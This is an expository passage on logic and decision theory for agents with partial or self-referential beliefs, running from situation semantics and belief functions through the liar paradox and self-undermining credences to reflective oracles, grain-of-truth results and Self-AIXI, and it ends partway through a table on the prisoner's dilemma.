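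Barwise objected to theories in which a sentence about one part of the world is also about everything else. Someone who says that the dog with the red collar belongs to his son makes no claim about the dogs of Tibet. He also thought theories based on possible worlds were impossible to compute with. In Richard Montague's theory of language, the meaning of "talk" must specify who talks in every possible world. With ten individuals and five worlds, there are 2⁵⁰ possible meanings, or about a quadrillion. An adverb such as "rapidly" turns each of these meanings into another, so writing out the meaning of one adverb would take about a quadrillion entries. This is an argument against writing out the whole table, but a short rule might specify the same function, just as a small causal diagram can determine the probabilities of a billion worlds.

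Reports of what people see provide a different argument, and work on them helped lead Barwise away from possible worlds. Suppose Beryl sees Meryl feed the animals. In classical logic, "Meryl feeds the animals" is equivalent to "Meryl feeds the animals, and Bob either smiles or doesn't", so both are true in the same complete worlds. But the scene Beryl saw may not have included Bob. A theory based on situations can distinguish the two sentences because a scene without Bob supports only the first.

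Situation theory can also express the copying rule. In *Situations and Attitudes*, Barwise and Perry (1983) use "constraints" between types of situations to explain how one situation can carry information about another. For example, smoke carries the information that there is a fire. Similarly, a constraint could link situations in which an odd bit is 1 to situations in which the next bit is also 1. The description of bit 13 then need not mention bit 14, and an agent that knows the constraint can infer one from the other.

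Persistence is harder to maintain for sentences containing "every" or "the". "Every dog is asleep" may be true of the kitchen but false of the whole house. "The dog" refers to Jackie in a situation where Jackie is the only dog, but to nothing in a larger situation with two dogs. Barwise solves this by including places and times in the analysis. "Every dog in the kitchen at noon is asleep" stays true as the situation grows, provided the original situation included the whole kitchen.

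John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had used the word "situation" differently in a 1969 paper on artificial intelligence. They defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, which is too large for anyone to describe fully, so a program stores only some facts about it. For Barwise and Perry, the situation itself can be partial. They also denied that other possible worlds exist, although they accepted that this world could have been different. Angelika Kratzer and others later treated situations as parts of possible worlds. An agent can therefore reason with situations whether or not they belong to complete worlds.

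### Explicit and implicit belief

In a standard logic of belief, an agent believes whatever is true in every complete world it considers possible. It therefore believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience. A Bayesian agent has the same problem, because a logical truth holds in every world and so has probability 1.

In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) wanted an account of belief that would suit systems for storing knowledge and be easier to compute with. The paper replaces complete worlds with a set of situations. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation in the set supports it. It implicitly believes a sentence if the sentence is true in every complete world that fits one of those situations. Implicit beliefs therefore include the logical consequences of the explicit ones. Suppose every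 situation in the set supports "it is raining", but some leave open whether petrol costs more than it did last year. The agent then explicitly believes that it is raining, but only implicitly believes that petrol either costs more than it did last year or doesn't.

Partial situations alone don't remove all the unwanted beliefs. Suppose the agent explicitly believes "it is raining" and "either it isn't raining or the picnic is off". If a consistent situation supports both sentences, it must also support "the picnic is off", because this inference is valid in Kleene's logic. The agent would then have to believe the conclusion explicitly, however little reasoning it had done.

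Levesque's logic blocks this inference by also allowing incoherent situations. Suppose that in one situation "it is raining" is both true and false, and "the picnic is off" has no value. This situation supports both premises, the second because "it isn't raining" is true there, but not the conclusion. An agent whose set includes this situation can explicitly believe the premises without explicitly believing that the picnic is off. The agent still believes the conclusion implicitly, because no complete world fits an incoherent situation.

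The same four possibilities (true, false, neither and both) appear in a logic that Nuel Belnap recommended for computers that collect information from several people. Suppose one user enters that p is true and q is false, and another that p is false. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the computer would have to conclude that q is true. In Belnap's logic, the conflict over p doesn't affect q.

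An agent in Levesque's logic still has some unrealistic beliefs. If it explicitly believes that it is raining, it also explicitly believes "it is raining or q" for any q, even if q is about something it has never heard of. *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988) stresses that logical omniscience has several sources, and never having thought of a question is a different limitation from failing to combine two beliefs. Another drawback is that the logic doesn't seem to allow beliefs about beliefs, according to *Levesque*, a University of Oxford web page about the logic.

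### From partial descriptions to action

These logics have no learning or decision rules of their own. An agent can add each new observation to its description and reject any hypothesis that contradicts it. But the string 001100001100 contradicts neither the hypothesis that even bits copy odd ones nor the one that every bit is a fair toss. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence favours copying, while a partial logic provides no way to favour either hypothesis.

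A partial description can also leave a decision unsettled. An agent that assigns values to outcomes can reject an act if another does better however the gaps in the description are filled. But the bet on bit 13 wins under some extensions of the description and loses under others, so the description gives the agent no reason to accept or refuse it.

One solution is to place probabilities on partial descriptions. In the theory developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, the agent divides a total of 1 among sets of outcomes. The share given to a set, called its mass, supports the claim that the outcome is somewhere in the set without favouring any member. The agent's belief in an event A is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A:

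Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

The plausibility of an event A is the total mass of the sets that overlap with A. In Ellsberg's urn, the 30 red marbles out of 90 give a mass of 1/3 to {red}, and the other 60 give a mass of 2/3 to {blue, yellow}.

| Event | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
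| blue or not blue | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the agent fully believes "blue or not blue" despite assigning no mass to {blue} alone. Belief functions therefore match supervaluation rather than Kleene logic, because they represent a partial description as a set of complete outcomes.

*A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation* (Bjorndahl 2025) shows how such masses can arise from evidence whose meaning is uncertain. A friend looks at a fair coin and says "heads". Beforehand, you thought there was a 60% chance that he would report accurately, a 20% chance that he would say "heads" regardless, and a 20% chance that he would say "tails" regardless. By Bayes' rule, there is now a 3/5 chance that he is accurate, in which case the report guarantees heads, and a 2/5 chance that he would have said "heads" anyway, in which case heads and tails are equally likely. The probability of heads is therefore 4/5.

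Bjorndahl defines belief as the probability that the evidence guarantees the event. Your belief in heads is therefore 3/5, your belief in tails is 0, and the remaining 2/5 supports neither. Bjorndahl proves that belief defined this way never exceeds the ordinary conditional probability. But you know the coin is fair, so you have no reason to bet as if the probability of heads might be only 3/5. In this case the belief function measures how much support the report provides, and the conditional probability is a better guide to betting.

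Every belief function determines a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions that result from dividing each mass among the outcomes in its set. In the urn, red always gets 1/3, and blue and yellow share 2/3 in any proportion, which gives the same credal set as before. The lower expectation of a bet is easy to calculate by multiplying each mass by the worst payoff in its set and adding the results. A $1 bet on "red or yellow" has a lower expectation of 1/3 × $1 + 2/3 × $0, or about 33 cents. The agent can then use any decision rule for credal sets.

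Some credal sets don't come from a belief function. Suppose all you know about another urn is that none of its three colours makes up more than half the marbles. The lower probability of each colour is 0, because the other two might make up half each. The lower probability of any two colours together is 1/2, because the third makes up at most half. To match these numbers, a belief function would need a mass of 0 on each colour and 1/2 on each of the three pairs. The masses would then add up to at least 3/2, but they have to add up to 1.

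Belief functions also don't settle how the agent should update. Suppose it learns that the marble from Ellsberg's urn isn't yellow. Dempster's rule removes yellow from every set and gives each set's mass to what remains of it, so {red} keeps 1/3 and {blue} now has 2/3. The agent gets a single distribution, the same one that maximum-likelihood updating gives, and would rather bet on blue. If it instead turns the belief function into a credal set, updates each member separately and follows the worst-case rule, it would rather bet on red, as before.

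## Can gaps or ranges in belief handle statements about the agent's own beliefs?

More detail usually fills the gaps in a partial description, but no amount of detail settles whether the liar sentence L, "L is not true", is true. If L is true, then what it states is the case, so L is not true. If L is not true, then what it states is also the case, so L is true. An agent with beliefs about its own beliefs can face the same problem, and several proposals for such agents borrow from theories of the liar.

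### Two accounts of the liar

Alfred Tarski avoided the paradox with a hierarchy of languages, each of which can describe truth only in the languages below it. Kripke objected in 1975 that ordinary statements can become paradoxical because of how the facts turn out. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) gives an example about credences, or degrees of belief. Smith, a candidate for prime minister, announces that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says that day. If Smith wins, his announcement was partly about itself, and no rule about wording could have excluded it in advance.

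Kripke allows such sentences but doesn't give all of them a truth value. At the start, no sentence has one. At each later stage, he uses Kleene's tables to work out new values from those of the stage before. "A is true" becomes true once A is true and false once A is false, and has no truth value until then.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "0 = 0" | gap | true | true | true |
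| B: "A is true" | gap | gap | true | true |
| C: "B is not true" | gap | gap | gap | false |
| "L or A" | gap | true | true | true |
| L: "L is not true" | gap | gap | gap | gap |

Because Kleene's tables are persistent, later stages add values but never change existing ones. After infinitely many stages, the process reaches a fixed point, where another stage adds nothing. L could get a value only if it already had one, so it never gets one.

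The "truth-teller", a sentence that asserts its own truth, also has no value at this fixed point. But if Kripke starts by making it true or false, it keeps that value. L has no value at any fixed point, so it is paradoxical by Kripke's definition.

The drawback is that nobody can truly assert in this language that L is not true, since that assertion is L itself. Kripke accepted that one has to move to a richer language to assert it. But someone can then use the richer language's word for "true" to build a new liar sentence.

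In a 1987 book, Barwise and the philosopher John Etchemendy gave the liar a truth value instead. On their account, every statement is about some situation and is true if that situation supports the fact the statement asserts. A liar about a situation s amounts to "s supports the fact that this statement is not true". If the statement were true, s would support the fact that it isn't true. Since s is part of the real world, the statement would then not be true. This is a contradiction, so the statement is false.

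The second half of the paradox doesn't follow, because the statement's falsity shows only that s doesn't support the fact that it is false. A larger situation can include that fact, so someone can truly say of the larger situation that the first statement is false. A new liar about the larger situation is false for the same reason, and its falsity lies outside that situation too. No situation can contain every fact, so no statement can be about the whole world. Unlike Kripke, who leaves the liar without a value, Barwise and Etchemendy call it false and leave each situation incomplete.

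### A credence that undermines itself

In an earlier example, someone reads the agent's probability that bit 13 is 1 and sets the bit to 1 exactly when that probability is below 1/2. Campbell-Moore adapts a more everyday case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if Alice's credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. The sentence S, "my credence in S is below 1/2", has the same structure.

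Only some beliefs that affect their own truth cause trouble. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, compares Alice's case with two others. In Greaves's original version, the boss promotes Alice with a probability of 1 minus her credence that she will be promoted. In the other, a climber must jump a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence.

| Case | Chance of the event if the credence is x | Credences that match the chance |
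|---|---|---|
| The climber | x | all |
| Greaves's original boss | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| The boss with a threshold | 1 if x is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none |

If the chance varies continuously with the credence, at least one credence always matches it. The threshold breaks this rule because the chance jumps from 1 to 0, so every credence Alice could have undermines itself, just as every probability for bit 13 did. She can work this out beforehand, so more evidence won't help her. (A reflective oracle deals with the jump by randomising at the threshold, and logical inductors, which keep revising their probabilities, settle close to it.)

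### Should the agent break the laws of probability?

The philosopher Michael Caie argued in 2013 that a rational agent may have to hold credences that violate the probability axioms. His argument, which Bowen sets out step by step, concerns S, the statement that the agent's credence in S is below 1/2. It assumes that the agent can introspect. If its credence in S is below 1/2, it has a credence above 1/2 that this is so, and likewise if its credence in S is 1/2 or more.

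S is the sentence "my credence in S is below 1/2". Suppose the agent's credence in S is below 1/2. By introspection, the agent then has a credence above 1/2 in S, which is a contradiction, so its credence in S must be 1/2 or more. By introspection again, it has a credence above 1/2 in "my credence in S is 1/2 or more", which is "not S". Its credences in S and "not S" then add up to more than 1, but the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to exactly 1.

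Caie keeps introspection and gives up the requirement that credences obey the laws of probability. He finds it implausible that rationality could require an agent to be ignorant of its own beliefs.

He also uses a standard defence of those laws to argue against them. According to this defence, credences that break the laws are needlessly inaccurate. One common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one). If the agent has a credence of 1/2 in both S and "not S", then S is false and the agent's inaccuracy is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest possible for credences that obey the laws. But if the agent keeps 1/2 for S and raises its credence in "not S" to 1, S is still false and the inaccuracy falls to 0.25.

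Caie made a similar case about calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Mahtani (2014) explains in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'* that Bas van Fraassen argued that an agent is irrational if one can tell in advance that its credences could not be calibrated. Van Fraassen derived the laws of probability from this principle, but Caie argues that it also has unwelcome consequences.

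Greaves gives an example that casts doubt on the argument from accuracy, because minimizing inaccuracy would require an agent to deny what she plainly sees. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain the first child is there, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best option is then a credence of 1/2 for each, which gives a total inaccuracy of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She can then be right about all ten, and her error about the first child brings her total inaccuracy to only 1.

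Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein respond that we should judge a belief by how well it fits the world, not by what it causes. This blocks Caie's argument, because raising the credence in "not S" helps only if we count the effect of the agent's credences on the truth of S.

In *Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) finds further problems with Caie's way of judging credences. It can require an agent to have negative credences, to give different credences to logically equivalent sentences, and to fail at introspection, which Caie had set out to protect. But introspection still clashes with the laws of probability, because that clash doesn't depend on accuracy.

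### Probabilities with only a range

Campbell-Moore's first solution extends Kripke's construction to probabilities by running it in several possible worlds at once. Caie (2011) had already presented a less general version in *Paradox and Belief*. Suppose an agent gives three worlds a probability of 1/3 each, and a sentence is true in the first, false in the second and open in the third. "Its probability is at least 0.3" is then true, because the first world alone contributes 1/3. "Its probability is at least 0.7" is false, because the first and third worlds together could contribute at most 2/3. "Its probability is at least 0.5" stays open. If the sentence never gets a value in the third world, its probability is a range from 1/3 to 2/3 rather than a single number.

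The range for S is 0 to 1, but related cases can have narrower ranges. If there is a 10% chance that Alice's boss is ill, and a colleague would then promote her regardless, the probability of her promotion ranges from 0.1 to 1. Sentences that don't depend on themselves keep their ordinary probabilities. But "S or not S" has no value in Kleene's tables, so it doesn't get a probability of 1. The agent has therefore given up part of standard probability theory.

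It also needs a new principle of introspection. Under the old principle, if the agent's probability for a sentence isn't at least 1/2, the agent is certain that it isn't. The agent has only a range from 0 to 1 for S, so viewed from outside the construction, its probability for S isn't at least 1/2. But inside the construction, "my probability for S is at least 1/2" has no value, so the agent can't be certain that this sentence is false.

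Campbell-Moore therefore adds the word "true" to the principle. If it is true, in Kripke's sense, that the probability isn't at least 1/2, then the agent is certain that it isn't. S doesn't meet this condition, so there is no contradiction. But the agent still can't recognise that it lacks a credence of 1/2 or more in S.

Limiting what the agent knows about its own beliefs can remove the contradiction even without ranges. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that an agent can keep precise probabilities if it knows each of them only to within open intervals, which don't include their endpoints. If its probability for S were below 1/2, it would know this and be certain of S, and if it were above 1/2, it would know that too and be certain that S is false. Its probability for S must therefore be exactly 1/2. The agent can't rule out that it is very slightly lower, so it can consistently remain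 undecided about S.

Another approach keeps both classical logic and precise probabilities, but never reaches a fixed point. In the "revision theory", L alternates forever between true and false from one stage to the next. Its probability at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which it was true, which goes 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2. Campbell-Moore developed a theory of this kind from work by Hannes Leitgeb, but found these frequencies hard to use as a model of an agent's beliefs.

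### Sets that map onto themselves

Campbell-Moore's second solution replaces Kleene's tables with a form of supervaluation. If an agent knew that its credence in S was below 1/2, it would adopt a credence of 1, and if it knew that its credence was 1/2 or higher, it would adopt 0. We can apply this rule to every credence in a set and collect the results.

| Set of credences in S | Set it leads to |
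|---|---|
| 0.3 alone | 1 alone |
| 1 alone | 0 alone |
| 0 alone | 1 alone |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| every number from 0 to 1 | 0 and 1 |

No single credence leads to itself, but the set {0, 1} does, because 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0. Campbell-Moore calls such a set a stable state and offers its existence as a new argument for imprecise probabilities. Every member is an ordinary probability distribution, so "S or not S" again has probability 1. The set as a whole has to be the agent's state of belief. It can't represent uncertainty about which member is the correct credence, because neither member leads to itself.

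Some sentences have several stable states. If Alice can do a handstand exactly when her credence that she can is at least 1/2, the stable states are 0, 1 and {0, 1}. If there is a 10% chance that a colleague will promote her regardless, the only stable state for her promotion is {0.1, 1}.

Campbell-Moore concludes that an agent that reasons about an imprecise agent becomes imprecise itself. Suppose Ann has a set of two credences in heads, 0.1 and 0.9, and Owen knows this. The sentence "Ann's credence in heads is below 1/2" is true for 0.1 and false for 0.9, so Owen's credences in that sentence are 1 and 0.

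Stable states always exist formally, because adding members to a set never removes anything from the set it leads to. But the empty set also leads to itself, so this doesn't guarantee a stable state with any members. For S, {0, 1} clearly avoids this problem. Theories of truth that use supervaluation have a similar problem, and *Supervaluation-Style Truth Revisited* (2025) explains that they need an extra condition to ensure that each stage leaves at least one permitted way of filling the gaps.

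More awkwardly, {0, 1} isn't a credal set in the usual sense. Credal sets are convex, so one that contains 0 and 1 must contain every number between them. The last row of the table shows that this full range isn't stable. Filling in the gap after every step would make it stable, but the set would then contain numbers such as 0.3, which no credence in S leads to. Campbell-Moore prefers to give up convexity.

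Campbell-Moore returned to the idea in the chapter *Indeterminate Truth and Credences* (2021), treating the agent's credences as indeterminate, much as supervaluation treats truth. Some of the resulting indeterminate states don't undermine themselves.

### Suspended judgment and revenge

Bowen reaches a similar position from everyday belief. People who neither believe nor disbelieve a claim can suspend judgment, and Bowen thinks Alice should do the same with S. A credence of 1/2 can't represent this attitude, because it makes S false, as any credence of 1/2 or more does. Bowen instead represents it by a set of credences in S, some above 1/2 and some below. In the simplest case, the set is the full range from 0 to 1. The agent then has no view about whether S is more likely than "not S". Bowen treats this as a definite attitude, not as uncertainty about which attitude the agent has. Caie's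 argument doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent has a single credence in S.

But S is about a single credence too, and an agent that suspends judgment doesn't have one. Bowen suggests that S is then neither true nor false. This may be acceptable for a sentence, but Alice's boss has to decide whether to promote her, and whoever sets bit 13 has to choose a 0 or a 1. If we specify what they do when they find a range of credences, the paradox can return.

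Suppose the boss promotes Alice if and only if every credence in her set is below 1/2. If every credence is below 1/2, she will get the promotion, and if she knows this, every credence should be 1. If any credence is 1/2 or more, she won't get it, and every credence should be 0. Neither {0, 1} nor the full range is stable any longer. Philosophers call this a "revenge" problem, because the solution to one paradox is used to construct another. Campbell-Moore credits a version of the worry to Jack Spencer. If the agent's state of belief is the whole set, an introspective agent should be able to recognise that, and the conflict with introspection returns.

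Bowen answers that it should be indeterminate which set Alice has. A set of sets can represent this, in this case the set whose two members are {0} and {1}. If Alice's set is {0}, she will get the promotion, which leads to {1}. If it is {1}, she won't, which leads to {0}. The collection of both sets therefore leads to itself, just as {0, 1} did one level down.

A boss who can read sets of sets will defeat this answer too. Bowen accepts that the series never ends and proposes adding another level of indeterminacy each time. The series resembles the growing situations of Barwise and Etchemendy. Bowen's proposal gives an answer for any particular boss, but a boss who could respond to every level at once could defeat any state of belief.

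Bowen's answer also requires weaker introspection. Bowen argues that a rational agent can tell what its definite attitudes are, but needn't be confident about an indeterminate attitude. As with Campbell-Moore's first solution, the agent avoids contradiction partly because it knows less about itself.

It is also unclear why indeterminacy should call for suspended judgment. Santorio and Williams, in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, examine the principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should be certain that it is determinate. Together with a few modest assumptions, this principle implies that you must reject any claim you are certain is indeterminate, which they find very implausible. Rejecting S would be self-defeating, because a very low credence in S makes S true. Bowen (2023), in *Indeterminacy and Imprecise Credences*, argues that no single attitude is right for every case of indeterminacy,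 and allows both sets of credences and sets of such sets.

### How should the agent bet?

An agent with a precise credence in S would normally pay up to that credence, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if S is true, and would sell the ticket for the same price. If its credence is 0, S is true, so it sells the ticket for nothing and has to pay out $1. If its credence is 0.6, S is false, so it pays 60 cents for a worthless ticket. A bookmaker who knows the agent's credence can always win at least 50 cents.

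For cases like this, Campbell-Moore advises, "Don't bet with your credences". An agent that knows its credence in S is 0 can work out that S is true, so it should pay up to $1 for the ticket. But it shouldn't raise its credence to match the price, because that would make S false. Anyone who defines credences as betting prices can't follow this advice.

An agent with the set {0, 1} is harder to exploit because it avoids a sure loss by not betting. The ticket's lower expectation is $0 and its upper expectation is $1, so under Walley's interpretation the agent won't buy it for any positive price or sell it for less than $1. If there is a 10% chance that a colleague will promote Alice regardless, her set is {0.1, 1}, and she would pay up to 10 cents for a $1 ticket on her promotion.

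Suppose the agent can't decline to bet. It must take either a $1 ticket on S or a $1 ticket on "not S", and may toss a fair coin to choose. Each ticket's lowest expected value across the set is $0. The coin toss is worth 50 cents under every member of the set, so the worst-case rule selects it. E-admissibility forbids the toss if the set is {0, 1}, because under each member, one ticket or the other is better. It allows the toss if the set is the full range from 0 to 1, because all three options are equally good when the credence is 1/2.

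If the set represents indeterminate credences, it may also be indeterminate which ticket the agent ought to take. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams discusses the same problem in ethics, where an agent needs guidance although there is no determinate fact about what it ought to do. Williams compares three kinds of answer and identifies the best version of each.

Refusing to bet can also forgo a sure gain. Suppose whoever sets bit 13 makes it a 1 exactly when the agent's lower probability for a 1 is below 1/2. If the agent holds the set {0, 1}, its lower probability is 0, so the bit will be 1. An onlooker who knew this would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bit is 1, but the agent turns it down. The agent could follow Campbell-Moore's advice and buy the ticket too, but only if it acts on the conclusion that the bit will be 1 without coming to believe it. If it became certain of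 that conclusion, its lower probability would rise to 1 and the bit would be 0.

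## Can an agent with complete hypotheses model itself?

Ranges of credences and truth-value gaps let an agent stay undecided about a bit that depends on its own opinion. A Bayesian agent that keeps single probabilities and complete hypotheses would instead need a hypothesis about whoever sets the bit, and that hypothesis would have to include a correct prediction of the agent.

### A program that does the opposite

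Suppose a program called a predictor can take the code of any other program and work out whether it will output 1 or 0. One can then write a program that obtains its own code, runs the predictor on it, and outputs the opposite digit. (The logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can obtain their own code.) The predictor is wrong about this program, so no predictor can be right about every program. Logicians call this a diagonal argument.

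Two players who only want to win can run into the same problem. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine both players as deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first is going to choose heads and the second predicts this, the second will choose tails. If the first predicts that in turn, it will choose tails too. They can't both predict correctly, whatever they choose. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, each simulation contains another, and neither finishes.

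More computing power doesn't solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever finish. A player with a halting oracle could predict ordinary programs, but in general it couldn't predict another player with the same oracle. A player with a stronger oracle could predict both of them, but not others with that stronger oracle, so the predictor must be a level above whatever it predicts. Tarski's hierarchy of languages has the same structure.

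### An oracle that randomises at the threshold

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each question specifies a program, an input and a threshold p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may choose its answer at random, with any odds.

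Suppose the contrarian program asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. It outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

| Probability that the oracle answers "yes" | Probability that the program outputs 1 | Answer the definition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always "yes" |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either, with any odds |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always "no" |
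| 1 | 0 | always "no" |

Only the middle row is consistent. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If another program queries the oracle on whether this probability exceeds 0.9, the oracle answers "no". By trying different thresholds, that program can estimate the contrarian's probability to any precision.

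Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the definition for all programs at once. They start with any proposed set of answers, work out how every program would behave given them, and find the answers that the definition allows for that behaviour. A general theorem guarantees a fixed point, where the proposed answers are among the allowed ones. The theorem requires the allowed answers to form a convex set, which they do because the oracle may randomise with any odds at the threshold. Randomising supplies the values between 0 and 1 that are missing from Campbell-Moore's stable set for the self-undermining credence.

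The agent described by Christiano and colleagues knows its own probabilities only to within open intervals. Its error can be infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive fraction, but like the oracle, it can't determine whether a probability exactly equals a given value.

The oracle also gives the agent a stable belief about bit 13, if whoever sets the bit has to consult the oracle about the agent's probability. That probability is then 1/2, which is correct because the bit depends on a fair coin toss. A bit-setter might instead calculate the agent's probability to more and more decimal places until it was clearly above or below 1/2, but this calculation never ends if the probability is exactly 1/2. The bit-setter in the original example could recognise a probability of exactly 1/2 and would then set the bit to 0, which makes 1/2 wrong. No program with a reflective oracle can do this,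 so the oracle solves the problem only for a bit-setter weaker than the original one.

When a program might run forever without outputting anything, the oracle splits the probability of that happening between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise nothing. Under the definition Kusum uses, the oracle must answer as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5, but the definition doesn't determine which number. The oracle thereby "completes" the program, turning it into a hypothesis whose probabilities add up to 1.

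### Hypotheses that contain other Bayesian agents

An agent with two actions can find the better one by asking the oracle a single question. Let U(1) and U(0) be the actions' expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a program that outputs 1 with the following probability does so more than half the time:

(U(1) − U(0) + 1) / 2

This number is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. In Matching Pennies, let h be the probability that the second player chooses heads. For the first player, heads is worth h and tails is worth 1 − h, so the formula gives h. If h were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and h would be 1. The only consistent result is that both players choose heads half the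 time.

This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Each player's two actions are equally good, and the oracle breaks the tie at random, so the players randomise without setting out to.

These players know each other's code, but players who have to learn about each other need hypotheses about each other's policies. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior has a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually use. The "grain of truth problem" is to find a large set of policies that contains the best responses of players whose beliefs range over that set.

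It is easy to find small sets of policies that contain a best response to any beliefs about which policy in the set the other player follows. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only policies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives these policies, one of them is a best response. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that this no longer holds if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The best response may then be outside the set. Adding it changes what the other player should expect, which changes that player's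 best response, and so on.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. The oracle completes any that lose probability. A program with the oracle can also average these hypotheses and find the best policy for any of them. An environment that contains other Bayesian agents of the same kind is therefore one of the hypotheses. Ordinarily, a Bayesian agent has to do more computing than any environment it considers. Here the agent and its environment can be equally powerful, because the agent asks the oracle about other agents instead of simulating them. (Kusum shows that a forecaster built on the same hypotheses can also learn from incomplete models.)

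No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers exactly, because a program could then calculate the answer about itself and do the opposite. But Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracles are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although one can't generally tell how close the guesses are at any point. At stage k, the program takes the first k questions and a finite list of possible answers to them. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check whether the answers violate the definition of a reflective oracle. If some answers pass, it moves on to stage k + 1, and if none do, it backtracks. It backtracks to each stage only finitely many times, so its answers eventually converge.

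*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) states that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game but not each other's policies. The 2024 paper completes the solution with a set of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses of Bayesian players. If these players know which repeated game they are in, their play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round each choose heads about half the time.

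Earlier theorems seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar's result assumes that every randomising policy in the set has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some minimum probability. Another diagonal argument shows that the oracle's set doesn't meet this condition. In round t, a policy can query the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and do the opposite of what that program would do. Each deterministic program on the list therefore at some point takes an action that this policy would never take.

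Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that convergence fails if one adds a small random number to each payoff. Two actions then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players have no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because they consider only a countable set of games, which excludes most such payoffs. They also note that the way the oracle completes programs that run forever can give two actions exactly the same value. Whether the players can reach equilibrium therefore depends partly on how the oracle fills in what some hypotheses leave open.

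### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, plans by working out the best choice at every future step. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its future choices instead. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It values each available action by assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value.

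The original argument that Self-AIXI performs well assumed that the agent's actual policy was among its hypotheses about itself, but Self-AIXI's designers had not found a set of policies for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues showed that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form such a set.

A grain of truth about itself doesn't guarantee that the agent chooses well. Suppose it can take a safe reward of 0.2, or try for a reward of 1 that requires two correct actions in a row. If it thinks it has only a 10% chance of getting the second action right, the attempt has an expected reward of 0.1, so it takes the safe reward. It then never reaches the second action, so it may never find out if its estimate was too low. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI's behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that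 the agent sometimes act at random, and proves that this version becomes approximately optimal in the long run without the original argument's unjustified assumptions.

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can learn nothing about other agents from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents have hypotheses about whole "universes", and each hypothesis assigns probabilities to both the agent's actions and its observations.

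Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma and considers two universes equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in the first universe and 0.1 in the second. If the agent learns that it has cooperated, its probability that the other player cooperates becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it learns that it has defected, this probability becomes 0.18. Each player's payoff is 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

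| How the agent treats its own action | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence about which universe it is in | 2.46 | 1.72 |
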